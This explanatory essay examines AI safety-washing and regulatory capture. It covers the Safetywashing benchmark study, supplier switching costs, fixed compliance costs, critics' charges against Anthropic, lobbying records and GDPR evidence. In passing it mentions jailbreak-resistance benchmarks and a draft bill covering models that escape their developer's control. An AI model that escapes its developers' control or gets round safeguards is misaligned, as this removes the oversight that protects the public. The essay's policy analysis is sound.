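Safety-washing means presenting something as a contribution to safety when it mainly serves another purpose, such as image, sales or capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the conditions that make it possible by asking whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety instead measure a model's capability.

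The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single combination of test scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

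| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
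| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a bigger model, and then report the result as progress on safety. As an example, Ren and colleagues cited Google DeepMind, which had reported one part of a bias test, BBQ, as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that part only to check whether a model could answer questions when the context was clear.

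A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because people are better off with a model that avoids misconceptions, even if it does so only because it is more capable. Motives can't be inferred from a correlation either, and the researchers thought that some safety-washing came from habit or from the way scientists apply for grants. The negative correlation for weapons knowledge is nearly automatic, because models that know more score worse on that benchmark. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

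The study bears on competition because many of the scores also correlated with the computing power used in training (83.1% for TruthfulQA). A buyer who compared suppliers on such a benchmark would tend to prefer the companies with the most computing power, and might think they were choosing on safety. Resistance to jailbreaks is better evidence that a company has worked on safety, since making a model bigger doesn't provide it automatically.

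### What it costs to change AI supplier

A restriction with a poor safety case harms customers less if they can easily leave. For example, an imaginary firm with 100 staff might pay $240,000 a year for a closed model when it could get an open-weight one from a hosting company for $80,000. Switching would cost it $90,000: $40,000 to rewrite and test its prompts and software (400 hours at $100 an hour), $20,000 to retrain its staff (four hours each at $50 an hour), $20,000 to run both systems for three months, and $10,000 to review the new supplier's security and contract. The switch would save $160,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in about seven months.

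Anderson's reasoning about switching costs implies that, if the models were equally good and the firm looked two years ahead, the present supplier could charge the rival's price plus the cost of moving. That total is $250,000 over two years, or $125,000 a year. Lock-in could therefore explain only $45,000 of the $160,000 premium the firm pays each year. The other $115,000 would need another explanation, most likely that the present supplier's model is better.

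The result depends heavily on how the firm uses AI. If it had built hundreds of automated tasks around one company's tools and stored years of working data there, moving might cost five times as much, or $450,000. Lock-in alone could then let that company charge a premium of $225,000 a year, more than the firm pays now. This would resemble the lock-in that Anderson saw in cloud services. Firms have a reason to avoid that position, since the June shutdown of Fable 5 showed that a model can disappear within days of its release.

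The evidence on prices is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that business customers kept paying Anthropic premium prices despite complaints about cost and restrictions. Lock-in could explain this, but Anthropic's models also ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks, so customers may have wanted the best model. Kimi K3 offered nearly the same performance for much less. Techdirt judged it not quite as good as the leading American models, but said open-weight models could already do much of the work organisations need, leaving closed models for the hardest tasks.

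Amodei estimated that distillation helps Chinese models get to within as little as a few months of American ones. He was arguing for a crackdown on distillation, so he had a reason to stress how much it helps, but Kimi K3's performance also suggests that the gap is short. If it is, most of the premium in the example comes from staying ahead, and a company can protect that premium by slowing its competitors, even if its customers are free to leave. The bans on distillation and on building rival models therefore probably matter more for competition than anything that makes it harder to switch.

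## AI safety laws as a barrier to new competitors

A law binds competitors as well as the users who accept a company's terms of service, so a company that wanted to slow its competitors down might achieve more by lobbying than by banning distillation in its terms. Critics accuse the leading AI companies of lobbying for this purpose, and call it regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The accusation concerns a barrier to entry rather than lock-in, because customers would still be free to leave but would have fewer new firms to switch to.

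### Who pays a fixed cost

Suppose a safety law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on risk assessments, outside testing and legal advice, regardless of its sales. If the cost is *F* and a firm's revenue is *R*, the firm spends a share *F*/*R* of its revenue on compliance.

| Annual revenue | Share with no exemption | Share if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
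| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without an exemption, the smallest firm would probably close, while the largest would barely notice the cost and might gain overall from losing a competitor. Exempting firms with revenue below *T* removes most of this effect, because no firm then pays more than *F*/*T* of its revenue, which is 1% here. A firm just above the threshold still pays twenty times the share that the largest pays, but a cost of 1% of revenue rarely forces a company to close.

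A compulsory wait for approval can also favor established companies. If approval takes three months, an established company can keep selling its previous model in the meantime. A startup with no product yet that spends $2 million a month on staff and computers would spend $6 million before it earned anything. To help such a startup, an exemption has to cover the wait as well as the paperwork.

### Anderson's complaint about certification

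Anderson described a similar barrier in his FAQ on trusted computing. The licence for free software such as Linux lets anyone change it and pass it on. Anderson expected that a version for trusted computing would need a certificate, and that its sponsor would have to send the code to an evaluation laboratory, along with a mass of documents explaining why known attacks failed. He thought the evaluation would be "expensive enough to keep out the free software community", but lax enough that commercial companies could usually get bad code approved. Anyone could still modify the certified program, but their version would have no certificate and would not work with protected files.

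Safford answered that nobody certified code for the chip. All the chip's functions worked without an outside certificate, and IBM was preparing to release its own Linux code for it under a free licence. The evaluation that did exist covered the chip, not the code written for it. Safford was right about the system of 2002, and Anderson's complaint is best read as a forecast about Microsoft's plans, which came to little. Anderson's FAQ also mentioned a more ordinary barrier raised by the law professor Christian Koenig, that high membership fees would make it hard for small businesses to join the consortium.

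The complaint is still useful for thinking about AI, because a test can be too expensive for newcomers and still let dangerous products through. It also raises a difficulty with certifying anything that users may modify, which includes open-weight models.

### The charge against Anthropic

Critics accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture before the current dispute. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, but Congress never created one. The investor Marc Andreessen responded to his request in *Why AI Will Save the World* by comparing AI executives who wanted regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief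 AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture.

David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made the same charge on 14 October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

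By March 2026 he was more specific. He said on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips, and that this "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, he conceded that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors. The group paraphrased this concession, but his next word was "Regardless", which is consistent with the paraphrase. The concession strengthens his argument, since a rule can keep out newcomers whatever its supporters intended.

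Over the summer, David Sacks said that treating Chinese open-weight models as stolen goods would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, because American startups such as Cursor and Thinking Machines had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 (ChinaTechNews.com, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). In August he warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval while China went ahead.

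Licensing could exclude open-weight developers as well as raise their costs. They could not comply with a licence that required them to monitor use or withdraw a dangerous model, because nobody can recall released weights. Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). But liability poses a similar problem, because a developer who had to pay for any harm done with altered copies would face unlimited damages for products it no longer controlled. Europe's new product liability rules, which start on 9 December, partly avoid this by exempting open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that gives away weights to sell other services might not qualify.

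On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one. Sacks again called the proposal regulatory capture. He wrote that these "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, but that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

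Requiring a separate assessment for each custom model could take a much larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large lab's. Suppose each assessment costs $200,000. A lab that earns $10 billion from one family of models might need five assessments, or $1 million. A firm that adapts 50 models for business clients and earns $100,000 from each would have to pay $10 million on revenue of $5 million. Sacks would be right about a law that treated every adapted model as a new one and had no exemption for small firms. Whether he is right about a particular proposal depends on whether it has those two features.

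### What Anthropic and its defenders reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, called the first attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration on many issues, according to The Decoder. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He acknowledged that his venture capital firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025). In these replies, neither man addressed how the rules affect newcomers.

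Amodei addressed this in August 2026, saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs. He wrote that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, 2026).

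The texts support his claim about exemptions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires AI developers to publish their safety practices, imposes its heaviest duties only on companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. Anthropic cited the exemptions for startups when it endorsed the bill. Anthropic's own June 2026 framework would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counted four companies that meet these criteria, including Anthropic, and possibly Meta as a fifth.

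A challenger spending $1 billion on research would reach the threshold before it had much revenue, but a $5 million compliance bill would add only 0.5% to its spending. Paying for computers and researchers is a far greater obstacle. Amodei has said that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing.

Sacks's best answer is that thresholds become outdated. In October he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP still marked the frontier, and predicted that a bill Anthropic had drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He also granted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. A rough calculation supports his point about computing. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations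 take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Many startups can raise that much, so a test of computing alone would cover them, but Anthropic's framework would exempt them because it also tests revenue or research spending.

However, exempting small firms can leave dangerous models unregulated. Safety advocates have long warned that people can download small models and remove their safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Anthropic's framework also suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Such a threshold would improve safety by covering some of the small firms that the present thresholds exempt.

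Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, defended regulation by comparing AI with other industries. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and the car industry is concentrated for reasons other than vehicle inspections. He accepted that big restaurant chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about rules that require approval before release, because restaurants don't need a three-month inspection for each new dish.

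### Who lobbied for which rules

Both sides have money at stake. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in startups, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. On the other side, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf wants AI regulation, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. A general slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, but a slowdown limited to the largest labs would let smaller competitors, which are already only months behind, catch up.

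The companies' lobbying is better evidence than their interests because it shows what they were willing to support. SB 1047 would have required safety testing of models that cost over $100 million to train, and made their developers liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The following year, Nolan reported, Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53. Anthropic has also supported AI safety language in a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI has objected to that language, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

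If safety laws mainly protected the largest companies, those companies would probably support them. Yet Google opposed SB 1047, though it could have absorbed the cost more easily than Anthropic. Anthropic may have had a commercial reason to support such laws, since they would oblige rivals to match precautions it already took. But the rivals they covered were other large companies, so the laws would be a poor way to exclude startups. AI News reported that Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 for its "respect for technical reality".

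Campaign spending fits the same pattern. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Leading the Future, a group that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). Its backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Yet in November Brockman and Altman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact, so the leading companies' earlier opposition to regulation is weaker evidence of what they want now.

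Federal politics are harder to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill that sources told Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had at one point put the bill on hold. Anthropic could have wanted either stricter or weaker rules.

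### The leaked bill, and capture through weak rules

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the labs, and the labs could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

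Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. FRONTIER sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm to the developer from blocking the model, but would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did consider the draft better than FRONTIER on company security and on AI systems that escape containment.

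Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that lawmakers had wanted the company's framework written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like in law. He promised to revise the language on state laws. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), answered that when a company circulates a bill, it is showing what it is asking for.

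The draft fits Sacks's theory badly. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price, and cheap audits don't keep many startups out. Making models hard to block would protect small developers as much as large ones. Anderson had feared a test that was both expensive and lax, but the draft's audits looked mainly lax. Sacks could still be right that the draft covered too many firms, but its clearest benefit to Anthropic was protection from the government.

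Research on lobbying had already pointed to this kind of capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about how industry influences AI policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, control over information in 9, and influence through social status and through the media in 7 each.

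These counts reflect what informed people worried about and don't measure how often each method worked. Seventeen interviews are also too few to rank the methods with much confidence. Agenda-setting is consistent with either theory, since a company might use it to draw attention to catastrophic risks, as Sacks alleges, or to steer lawmakers away from strict rules.

### What happened under Europe's privacy law

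The best measurements of regulation's effect on small technology firms come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google's and Facebook's, so market concentration rose by 17% on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, although the law's effect lasted among advertising suppliers.

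The effect on phone apps was larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Using a model, they estimated that consumer surplus fell by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

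These results support the worry that regulation can favour large firms, but they are weak evidence about the AI proposals. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, and gives small firms only minor relief. Websites also dropped suppliers partly to reduce their own legal risk, a motive with no close equivalent under a law that requires audits of a few large labs. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework would exempt nearly all firms as small as the app makers that disappeared. The GDPR evidence would become much more relevant if lawmakers lowered the thresholds for coverage, or replaced them with a capability test that small developers also had to pass.
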